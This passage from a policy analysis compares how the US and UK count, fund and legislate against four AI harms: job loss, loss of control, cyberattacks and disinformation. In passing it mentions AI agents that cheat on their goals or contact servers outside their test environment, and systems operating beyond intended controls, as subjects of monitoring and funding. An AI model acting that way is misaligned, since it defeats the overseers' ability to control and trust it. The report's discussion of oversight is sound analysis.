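| **Job loss** (inequality and lower employment quality) | 36 (7) | 5.3% (1.0%) | Between 11 and 19% | 11% |
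| **Loss of control** (AI pursuing its own goals) | 38 (10) | 5.6% (1.5%) | About 17% | 9% |
| **Dangerous capabilities** (bears on cyberattack and loss of control) | 123 (40) | 18.0% (5.8%) | 21.5% | 12% |

The ranges are estimates because Saeri and colleagues' text gives no figure for disinformation, and none for inequality without new measures. With practical measures, all 24 risks kept at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and only five, not including disinformation, stayed above 10 per cent. Practical measures lowered the chance most for four other risks, by 8 to 10 points, so the figures for disinformation and inequality are probably no more than 8 points higher without new measures than with them. The 7 per cent for misinformation deserves some caution because it comes from PPC Land, a trade news site that misreported the experts' top concern.

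The cyberattack count is also uncertain. An appendix to the mapping study pairs the label for fraud with the definition of cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. If the labels are wrong rather than the definitions, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, 62 of them in detail. Only 20 per cent of the documents labelled as fraud mention finance, which is slight evidence that the labels are wrong. Either way, cyberattacks get far more attention than job loss.

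On these figures, job loss looks like the most neglected of the four harms. Federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons three times as often as job loss and set out measures against them seven times as often. Yet the experts rated cyberattacks and weapons almost level with job loss for risk of catastrophe, at 12 and 11 per cent, if practical measures are taken. Loss of control looks the next most neglected, with about as few documents as job loss and a slightly lower risk. Disinformation looks well covered for its risk of catastrophe, though 22 per cent of the experts named it among their top three concerns, behind only weapons and cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

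The category of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and deception, complicates this ranking because it overlaps with both cyberattacks and loss of control. Saeri and colleagues classified a risk under cyberattacks and weapons if the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if the harm could also happen without such use.

Nobody can divide the 123 documents between the two harms without reading them. If all of them concerned loss of control, and none were among the 38 that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 161 documents would address loss of control. The true figure is therefore between 6 and 24 per cent of the documents. Anyone who cites the 38 documents as proof that Washington has ignored rogue AI is relying on the lowest possible count.

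The thin coverage also extends well beyond the four harms. The experts gave five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with practical measures. Many documents cover two of them, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Fewer cover the other three, inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power. Thirty-eight documents mention environmental harm, but only two set out measures against it. Just 21 mention the concentration of power, which the experts gave an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe without new measures, and one treats it in detail. If federal bodies have neglected something, it is the economic and social effects of AI in general, not just job loss.

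### What the experts' odds can support

The odds cover disasters of different sizes. PPC Land quoted an expert who pointed out that 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 would together lose more than $1 million in a year without work, which counts as "substantial" harm. By the same arithmetic, two million workers, little more than 1 per cent of the American workforce, would lose $100 billion in a year without work, which meets the definition of a catastrophe. An AI-designed pathogen that killed a million people could also meet that definition, but the loss would be at least a hundred times greater, because US agencies commonly value each life saved at over $10 million.

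A reader who treats an 11 per cent chance of catastrophic unemployment as equal to a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack could therefore be wrong by a wide margin. But an attack can also count as catastrophic through financial damage alone. While testing the survey, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, partly because some existing harms cost more than that each year, for which they cited an estimate of cybercrime damage. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

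They also warn that the odds are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks without new measures runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. If the estimates with practical measures are similarly uncertain, the differences between 12, 11 and 9 per cent mean little. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher odds to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who worked on both projects, told Burnham that the researchers were not saying these things would definitely happen.

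Exaggerating every risk equally would not change the ranking, but Saeri and colleagues thought their experts could probably picture a security disaster more easily than gradual social change. That bias would make job loss look safer than it is, and the federal documents would then neglect it by more than the table suggests. Adding the odds together would not give the overall danger from AI because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

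A more basic problem is that the experts, like the Environmental Protection Agency's staff in 1987, ranked danger and not the value of acting against it. The fall in the odds between the two scenarios is a rough guide to that value:

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 points |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points |
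| **AI pursuing its own goals** | About 17% | 9% | 8 points |
| **Concentration of power** | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points |
| **Inequality and unemployment** | Between 11 and 19% | 11% | Probably 8 points or fewer |

By this standard, loss of control seems at least as neglected as job loss. One expert said the figure for inequality falls little because inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". The standard is crude, because a risk that starts high has further to fall and each expert could imagine different measures. Still, this column would be more useful than the others to a lawmaker who cared about results, though Saeri and colleagues did not ask directly which measures would work.

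### What the document counts can support

The counts also have problems. AGORA includes bills as well as laws, and Congress passes only a small fraction of its bills, so most of the 684 documents are probably proposals. Proposals take little effort to introduce and show what sponsors wanted to be seen working on. A sponsor who reintroduces the same proposal in a new Congress may add another document without any further effort.

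Every document also counts the same, even if it is a single section of a longer law. One section of an act on flood forecasting, which sets up a hydrology research fellowship and lists AI as a possible topic, has the same weight as a major executive order. A government could publish 50 papers that mention disinformation and do less about it than one well-funded enforcement office.

The scoring adds more uncertainty, especially for the rarer harms. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. If the model overlooked job loss in 2 per cent of the 648 documents where it found none, the true count would be about 49 instead of 36, an increase of a third. If it wrongly found job loss at the same rate, about a third of the documents now counted would have to be removed. No plausible error of this kind would make job loss as common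 as cyberattacks, but it could easily reverse the order of job loss and loss of control.

The scoring rules may also undercount work on jobs, because a document counts only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill to pay for workers' training in AI would probably score nothing on job loss unless its drafters had described that harm.

AGORA usually excludes laws that affect AI but don't mention it, such as unemployment insurance law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It therefore understates federal effort on both job loss and cyberattacks. This omission alone cannot explain why documents about AI mention one of these harms three times as often as the other.

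The comparison that Hung and colleagues did make shows how misleading the omission can be. Experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted each rating *v* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (*v* − 1)/4, then calculated a gap by subtracting the share of the documents on that risk that also mention the sector. A sector rated 4 that appears in 30 per cent of the documents has a gap of 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

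Finance had the largest gap of any sector. Its typical rating was 5, or "extremely vulnerable", on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention finance, compared with 392 for public administration. But banks and insurers are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, under laws that mostly don't mention AI. Hung and colleagues noted this and presented the gaps as places to investigate. Their formula also makes positive gaps almost automatic, since experts rated most sectors above 2.5 and few documents discuss many sectors at once.

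The survey and the documents predate the attack on Hugging Face, so neither reflects the bills that followed it. Many of the documents are also years older than the survey. A committee that ignored rogue AI agents in 2021 may have judged reasonably on the evidence it had, even if experts in 2025 would have advised otherwise.

### Why so few documents deal with job loss

Even with these allowances, a threefold difference in mentions and a sevenfold difference in detailed treatment need an explanation. Hung and colleagues suggest two. One is that lawmakers write most readily about risks that fit an existing regulatory category. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 documents and loss of privacy in 184, and agencies have dealt with both problems for decades. Job loss is gradual and indirect, and no single party is clearly responsible for it.

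The other explanation is that people disagree about the questions of fairness that inequality raises, which makes it hard for a government to agree on a rule. This explanation is weaker, because discrimination by AI systems is at least as politically contentious and still receives attention. 87 documents mention it and 37 of those treat it in detail, a greater depth than disinformation receives. Long-established law forbids discrimination but not job loss, which favours the first explanation. Eight of the 18 state committee reports also mention job quality or inequality, despite the disagreement about fairness.

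The first explanation is also incomplete. Dangerous capabilities had no regulatory tradition, yet they appear in 123 documents. Their connection with weapons probably helped, because the national security agencies already had reason to write about them. National security is the most often mentioned sector in the archive, appearing in 415 documents, 282 of which give it good coverage.

Party politics is a third possibility, but it is hard to test with these totals because Hung and colleagues did not separate their counts by year or by the sponsor's party. The six years include Democratic and Republican control of the White House and of each chamber of Congress, yet they produced only 36 documents, so neither party seems to have given AI's effect on jobs much attention when it was in power. A change of control may have altered the mix of documents without making job loss prominent under either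 party.

The evidence also arrived late. The Stanford study of young workers in occupations exposed to AI appeared in 2025, near the end of the period. Before that, a legislator who wanted to act on AI-related unemployment had mostly forecasts to cite. A legislator could also expand unemployment insurance or training without mentioning AI, and the archive would not include that law.

### Signs of merging

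Federal documents mention the four harms at different rates and not often together, which suggests that lawmakers did not treat them as one threat. The shares range from 5 per cent for job loss to 19 per cent for disinformation. Only 36 of the 684 documents mention job loss, so at most about one in 20 could have merged all four harms. At least a third mention none of the four, even using the higher count for cyberattacks.

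The evidence gives more support to a looser kind of merging, in which drafters list several dangers and act on few. The counts for all 24 risks add up to 2,628 mentions, 796 of them with good coverage, so the average document mentions almost four risks and sets out measures against about one. Hung and colleagues raised the possibility of "symbolic governance", meaning that officials acknowledge a risk without turning it into enforceable terms, but added that length and detail alone cannot establish this. An innocent explanation is that a bill's opening findings often list every reason for concern, while its operative clauses deal with the one problem its sponsor chose.

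The merging hypothesis also predicts measures too general to reduce any particular harm, and the counts are more suggestive on this point. Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, gets in-depth coverage in 107 documents, more than any other risk. Security weaknesses, opaque decision-making and unreliable systems follow, with between 71 and 73 each. Cyberattacks and weapons have 48. Stronger oversight and more reliable systems could help against many harms, though hardly against job loss.

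Alarm about a merged AI threat could explain the emphasis on security, transparency and reliability, but so could the government's own use of AI. Public administration appears in more than half of the documents on every broad type of risk, so much of the archive may be rules for that use, and a careful buyer would ask about all three. Counting which risks appear together in each document, year by year, would help to separate the two explanations. If merging spread with public alarm, unrelated harms should appear together more often after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out.

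## Where public money and staff have gone

Spending shows a government's priorities better than the number of documents it writes, but it is harder to trace. Neither the United States nor Britain publishes its spending by type of AI harm, and most of the money that reduces cyberattacks or supports people out of work comes from programmes older than the AI debate. Much of the money that governments do label as AI spending supports industry. Most of the rest goes to security, and very little to addressing job loss or misinformation.

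### Two offices that test models

The US government tests advanced AI models at a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created the office as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Developers give both offices access to their models voluntarily.

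| Office and period | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| **CAISI, fiscal 2026** | Up to $10m from Congress, plus about $5m from a loan | Probably a few dozen |
| **CAISI, request for fiscal 2027** | $27m | 34 more positions |
| **AISI, 2025/26** | £66m | Over 100 technical staff |
| **AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in 2025** | £60m a year | No figure |
| **AISI, addition of October 2026** | £120m | No figure |

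Federal Budget IQ quoted the agreement in which Congress set the $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the office had also borrowed $10 million over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. The British plan comes from DSIT (2025), which described £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. The staff figure comes from DSIT (2026). If the extra £120 million covers the same four years as the plan, it raises AISI's budget by half.

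Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The funding figures differ mainly because only Transformer counted the loan. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends much less than Britain on testing their models.

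The gap seems to affect results. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may report weaknesses privately, so this is only suggestive. NIST proposed to judge CAISI's extra money by the number of evaluation reports it publishes, with a target of eight in 2027 instead of four. In June, however, the administration stopped the office from publishing such reports. Unless that changes, CAISI will miss the target however well it spends the money.

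CAISI also lacks stable leadership. It has had no permanent director for months, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money, while others feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings.

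Congress has been slow to give it more. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved a bill in June to establish the office in law. Some members wanted to authorise something closer to the $100 million in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Transformer reported that a procedural rule stopped them by limiting the bill to the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million.

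Neither office publishes its spending by harm. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The agent security team's work is closest to loss of control, since it studies agents that cheat on their goals as well as agents hijacked by outsiders. No team focuses on job loss or misinformation. None of the six was hiring at the end of September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

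### What one "Artificial Intelligence" line pays for

A budget line labelled "AI" can pay for work against several harms, for work against none, or for promoting the technology. In its request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026, NIST asked for $73 million and 127 positions under the heading "Artificial Intelligence", up from $56 million and 93 positions the year before. Someone looking for the share that reduces a particular harm can narrow it down in steps:

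1. CAISI would get $27 million. The other $46 million would pay for NIST's wider AI work on guidelines, benchmarks and standards, which NIST justified as a way to "solidify American dominance".
2. Of CAISI's $27 million, $11 million is its existing budget, which NIST did not divide by subject.
3. Of the $16 million increase, $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI protecting "free speech and American values".
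4. The remaining $11 million would pay for rapid tests of models' performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. NIST named cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats among CAISI's subjects, along with the study of Chinese models, but put no amount on any of them.

Two of the 34 new positions are for senior cyber offence specialists, whose salaries would total $313,192 a year, about 2 per cent of the increase. This is the only part of the increase that a reader can confidently assign to one of the four harms. The true share for cyberattacks must be higher, because scientists with general job titles would also work on them. NIST gave no amount for loss of control, job loss or misinformation.

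Even the total is uncertain, because *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from June (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists CAISI's requested budget as $28 million, not $27 million. The difference is small, but it is more than three times the two specialists' salaries.

Larger totals are even less informative, and anyone who read them as spending on AI's dangers would greatly overestimate what the United States and Britain spend. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2026 budget combines AI with carbon dioxide removal, quantum science and cybersecurity in a single $1.25 billion figure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes money for using AI in science, not for preventing harm from it. Britain's £2 billion AI plan from 2025 included £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The other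 88 per cent was for things such as computing power and a fund for British AI companies. A further £1.1 billion UK government plan is for chips and computers.

### Britain's budget of October 2026

Spending in Britain's latest budget is much easier to divide by purpose. In October, the chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million for AI, including about £480 million for security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026; Koopman, in *Budget 2026*, 2026).

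| Purpose | Amount | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Biosecurity, including a new laboratory** | £165m | Biological threats, outside the four harms |
| **AI Security Institute** | £120m | Several, with no split |
| **Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure** | £70m | Cyberattack |
| **National Cyber Shield** | £60m | Cyberattack |
| **National Agentic Security Unit** | £40m | Loss of control |
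| **Cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and councils** | £24m | Cyberattack |
| **Study of AI's effect on jobs and industry** | £10m a year | Job loss |

Measures against cyberattacks got £154 million across three items. The National Agentic Security Unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Such behavior is almost exactly what loss of control means, and the unit appears to be the first body in either country with a budget for that harm alone. None of the measures that HM Treasury listed under "AI Security" concerns misinformation.

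The agentic unit is the best example of funding that followed a vivid case. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to the security incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. But the unit got about a twelfth of the money for security, while the largest sum went to biosecurity. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would add up to £200 million of model credits to the biosecurity work. The offer may have made that project more attractive to ministers, but credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can spend them only on the two companies' models.

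HM Treasury merged the harms in its announcement, warning of "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", but gave most of them separate budgets. The separate budgets matter more than the wording because an official who runs a £40 million unit for rogue agents cannot easily spend the money on something else.

Job loss got the least, at £10 million a year. Over four years that would come to £40 million, the same as the agentic unit, and it would pay for understanding how AI changes work, not for supporting people who lose their jobs. The government had already announced an AI economics institute in March to monitor productivity and jobs, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. DSIT also plans to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030 and is spending £187 million on digital and AI skills through the TechFirst programme. The training may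 help some workers keep their jobs, but it is also meant to speed up the use of AI, which could put other people out of work.

AISI has not filled the gap. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, which was investigating AI and the future of the workforce, complained that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. The delay suggests that questions about work were not urgent for AISI, though it may have been poor administration.

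### Money without an AI label

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a budget of a little under $3 billion in 2025, roughly 200 times what CAISI has this year. Nobody can separate out the part spent on countering AI-assisted attacks, either in CISA's budget or in the FBI's spending on cybercrime.

American spending figures for job loss are even harder to interpret. No amount for workers displaced by AI has turned up in the Labor Department's budget. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the department was to set up a research hub on AI and work and let states use existing retraining funds for workers at risk, but the plan could not itself provide new money. States received about $1.1 billion in 2024 to retrain and place workers who had been laid off for any reason. Unemployment insurance pays out tens of billions of dollars a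 year.

By this wider measure, job loss gets far more money than the other three harms. But the money doesn't reach the people researchers have found to be harmed. Workers generally need recent earnings to qualify for unemployment insurance, and a programmer who leaves college and never finds a first job has none. Retraining funds for laid-off workers exclude her too. More money for the same programmes would therefore do little for young people shut out of work by AI unless Congress also changed who qualifies.

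A programme specifically for people who lose work to AI would have difficulties. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to imports or offshoring, but Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. Workers would find it at least as hard to prove that AI was the cause.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted the new name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. The risks listed in Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom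 of speech.

Kyle deliberately ranked weapons and crime above discrimination when AISI's remit was narrowed, and said so publicly. He also said that AISI's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with a narrower remit unless the institute had done little on bias before. AISI has not published its earlier spending by subject, so the size of the change is unknown.

AISI continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed, although Kyle had not included it among his examples. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that AISI was researching it. Another minister had described AISI's remit in July 2025 as giving governments a scientific understanding of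 the risks of advanced AI (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025)), a description broad enough to cover almost any harm.

Politics probably contributed. A few days before Kyle's speech, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and "ideological bias" in AI. Critics suspected that British ministers wanted to please the new US administration. The timing is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it, and a government worried about terrorism could have made the same choice anyway.

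Merging distinct harms under one term offers a partial explanation for the change in wording, though not one the hypothesis predicts. "AI safety" had come to mean everything from biased hiring software to extinction, so a minister who wanted to keep work on catastrophic risks and drop work on bias had a reason to replace "safety" with "security". The new word also groups unlike harms, and now covers nerve agents, hacking, investment scams and abuse images.

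The loss to victims of bias may be modest. Britain's equality and data protection regulators have legal powers that AISI never had, so a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool would not have gone to AISI anyway. But she did lose a body with the technical staff to show how such a tool goes wrong.

### The American cuts of 2025

In the United States, the government turned against a whole line of work. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order on free speech which accused the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation to censor Americans. Several agencies then ended or reduced related work:

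- **FBI, February.** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated other governments' covert attempts to influence Americans.
- **CISA, February and March.** The agency put more than a dozen people who worked on election security on leave. It also ended about $10 million a year for the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that warned election offices and state governments about cyberattacks.
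- **State Department, April.** Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that countered foreign disinformation. Its predecessor had a budget of about $61 million and some 120 staff before Congress let it expire in December 2024.
- **National Science Foundation, April.** The foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, saying it would not support work that could be used to restrict protected speech.

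The cuts to science are the hardest to measure. The foundation cancelled well over 1,000 grants that spring, but many were for widening participation in science, and there is no reliable total for grants on misinformation alone. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social scientists, reported that the president had proposed abolishing the foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House bill neither accepted nor rejected the idea, but would cut the foundation's total budget by 20 per cent.

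The officials gave much the same reason each time, that this work threatened free speech or had become a political weapon. Bondi added that the FBI had more pressing priorities. Their decisions concerned one harm, and they could make them without confusing disinformation with anything else. Most of the programmes were also older than ChatGPT and dealt with foreign propaganda or false claims about elections, whether people or machines had written them.

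The choice did affect cybersecurity, however. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed to cut CISA by another $707 million, about 70 times the annual payment to the Center for Internet Security that CISA had already ended. MeriTalk quoted the budget office's complaint that the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", and noted that CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, a loss of more than a quarter. The administration therefore cited a dispute about false content as its reason for proposing to cut money that helps defend hospitals and power companies against hackers.

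Efforts against disinformation and cyberattacks both suffered because one agency handled them. This is the clearest case in either country's budget of one harm losing money because of its association with another. But the association came from the shared agency, and the people who used it were opponents of the work, not campaigners who had merged the harms to raise alarm. Congress may reject the proposed cuts. According to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026), the proposal is likely to change significantly before final approval.

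### Whether the money followed a merged threat

If public alarm that merges distinct AI harms were directing budgets, money would have followed publicity or gone to bodies with no power over any particular harm. The second has partly happened. CAISI and AISI study several dangers with the same staff and cannot order a company to do anything. But they do useful technical work, and their budgets are too small to account for much misallocation. CAISI's budget is about 2 per cent of the cut proposed for CISA.

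The first prediction fits the United States poorly. Congress approved $10 million for CAISI in January, and no large increase has turned up since the attack on Hugging Face. Britain did provide money after the incidents, but ministers divided it among particular harms. The ministers' priorities also roughly match the experts' concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, but not about job loss.

Existing institutions and party politics explain more of this pattern than the merging of AI harms does. Cybersecurity gets large sums because agencies for it already exist. Disinformation work lost its funding after a change of president. Unemployment insurance misses new graduates because legislators designed it for people who had held jobs. The weak support for young workers is the most likely to be a real misallocation, but it would exist even if every politician had kept the four harms apart.

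Better data could change this judgement. AISI and CAISI both organise their staff into teams by subject, so either could easily publish headcounts by harm. The Labor Department would need to know which layoffs AI had caused, information that Hawley and Warner's bill would collect. A full list of cancelled misinformation grants would show the total value of the 2025 cuts. No reliable total of philanthropic spending for 2025 or 2026 that separates the harms has turned up, so foundations may have filled some of these gaps or widened them. None of these figures would measure how much harm each dollar or pound prevented.

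## When treating harms together helps

One control may reduce several harms, even when those harms need separate budgets. If people who fear different harms work together, they may also win regulation that no group could win alone. Events in the United States since 2025 lend some support to both arguments, but neither approach does much for people who lose their jobs.

### Controls on the model itself

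Saeri and colleagues argued for shared controls when discussing their survey of 272 experts. The same AI model can help criminals break into networks, write disinformation and speed up work on weapons, so its developer can reduce many risks at once by training it to follow its operators' intentions, guarding its weights against theft, and filtering users' requests and the model's output. Companies that build products on the model, and the people who use them, would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms. The experts' ratings fit this view, as the median rating made developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks.

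Saeri and colleagues also gave a reason to make such controls compulsory. A developer that slows down to secure its model bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. A rule that applies to all of them removes the disadvantage of acting first.

Monitoring is one control that helps against three of the four harms. Staff can review much the same logs of a model's activity to spot a customer probing a hospital's network, an account turning out thousands of fake news posts, or an agent contacting servers outside its test environment. Monitoring is weakest against disinformation, because a false post often looks like an honest one. It also does not cover downloaded models. Better monitoring might still have shortened the attack on Hugging Face.

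Layoff reporting would help officials address job losses but not hacking. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026, companies would have had to report mass layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor", according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Officials could learn from those reports which workers were losing out, information they couldn't get from logs of a model's activity.

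Testing a model does not compensate displaced workers or train new ones. A safe model may eliminate more jobs than an unsafe one, since employers are more willing to rely on it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that testing has this limit. They argue for shared controls, but their survey did not measure the effect of any remedy.

The earlier example of a government with 100 units to spend shows how strong the argument could be. Spending *x* on a harm averted *a*√*x* units of it, with *a* at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the best split averted 54.8 units in all. Suppose job loss is the harm with *a* = 3, and add a shared control that averts 2√*x* units of each of the other three, or 6√*x* in total. The squares of the coefficients now add up to 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 36 = 66, so the shared control should get 36/66 of the budget, or 54.5 units, and the total harm averted rises to √(66 × 100), or 81.2 units.

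A shared control that is half as effective against a harm as the best specialised programme can therefore deserve more than half the money. But spending on job loss falls from 30 units to 13.6, and the job loss averted falls by a third. The change would be right if the government cared only about total harm, but displaced workers would have good reason to complain. The example also favours the shared control by assuming that none of its work duplicates that of the specialised programmes.

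### The Senate vote of July 2025

The best test of the political argument for joining harms was a fight over state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding back American firms in their competition with China (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*). The Senate's version tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funding (Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

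Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. People who fought the moratorium wanted to protect quite different things:

- **Children and artists.** Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that states were the ones protecting children online, along with the names, images and likenesses of entertainers, broadcasters and authors. Her state, the home of country music, has had a law against unauthorised AI voice clones since 2024.
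- **Consumers and workers.** In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), the group described states as the only bodies seriously trying to protect either. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, mentioned state action on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).
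- **People worried about advanced AI.** They wanted states to be free to regulate frontier developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered three such bills, all built around transparency, the most significant of the state proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt.

Supporters of the moratorium tried to split this alliance one harm at a time. Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exemptions for some favoured laws, such as those protecting children or country musicians, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported. Other opponents replied that states would still be unable to protect consumers from a fast-changing technology, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Cantwell said the deal did nothing for children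 either. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, Susan Collins and Edward Markey in an amendment to remove the whole moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)).

The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and some Republicans objected to Washington overruling the states on any subject. But the alliance helped people worried about advanced AI, because it left California free to enact SB 53 that September. SB 53 was still only a bill at the time of the vote, and few senators would have fought for it alone. It survived because many more cared about children, singers and the powers of their own states.

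Coalitions can easily defend existing laws because they don't have to choose between harms, as they do when drafting a new law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition to the June 2026 draft from industry, civil society and labour, so a bill on many subjects can unite its opponents as well as its supporters. Similarly, in December 2025, many narrow children's safety bills won support from both parties, but the broader ones divided them (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

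### Preemption as a form of merging

The moratorium itself came from merging harms, because its drafters treated state laws against very different harms as one obstacle. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force at the time of the vote and nearly 1,000 more proposed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that in the same week Rhode Island enacted laws on sexual and political deepfakes, Connecticut's governor signed one on sexual deepfakes, and Pennsylvania's signed one on deepfake fraud. The moratorium could have blocked many such laws, depending on how courts read its exemptions. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced them with "essentially nothing".

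The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also relied on the merged total of a thousand bills. That total overstates how many rules any one company would face, because more than a quarter of the 2025 bills concerned deepfakes, and many of those mainly burden the people who make or publish deepfakes. The complaint is stronger for rules on frontier developers, since California, New York and Illinois now impose similar duties on the same few companies.

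Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been in dispute ever since. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new Republican attempt at preemption in November 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traced most of the later attempts. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also reported a Senate draft from September.

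| Date | Attempt | State laws at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | New language from Republican leaders | AI laws in general |
| **December 2025** | Executive Order 14365 | Any that a new Justice Department task force defeats in court; states with "onerous" AI laws also lose some broadband money |
| **March 2026** | White House recommendations to Congress | Any stricter than a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
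| **June 2026** | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
| **July 2026** | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Those that conflict with federal rules, with Colorado's as the example |
| **July 2026** | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| **September 2026** | Senate negotiators' draft | AI laws in general |
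| **November 2026** | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Only those weaker than the federal law |

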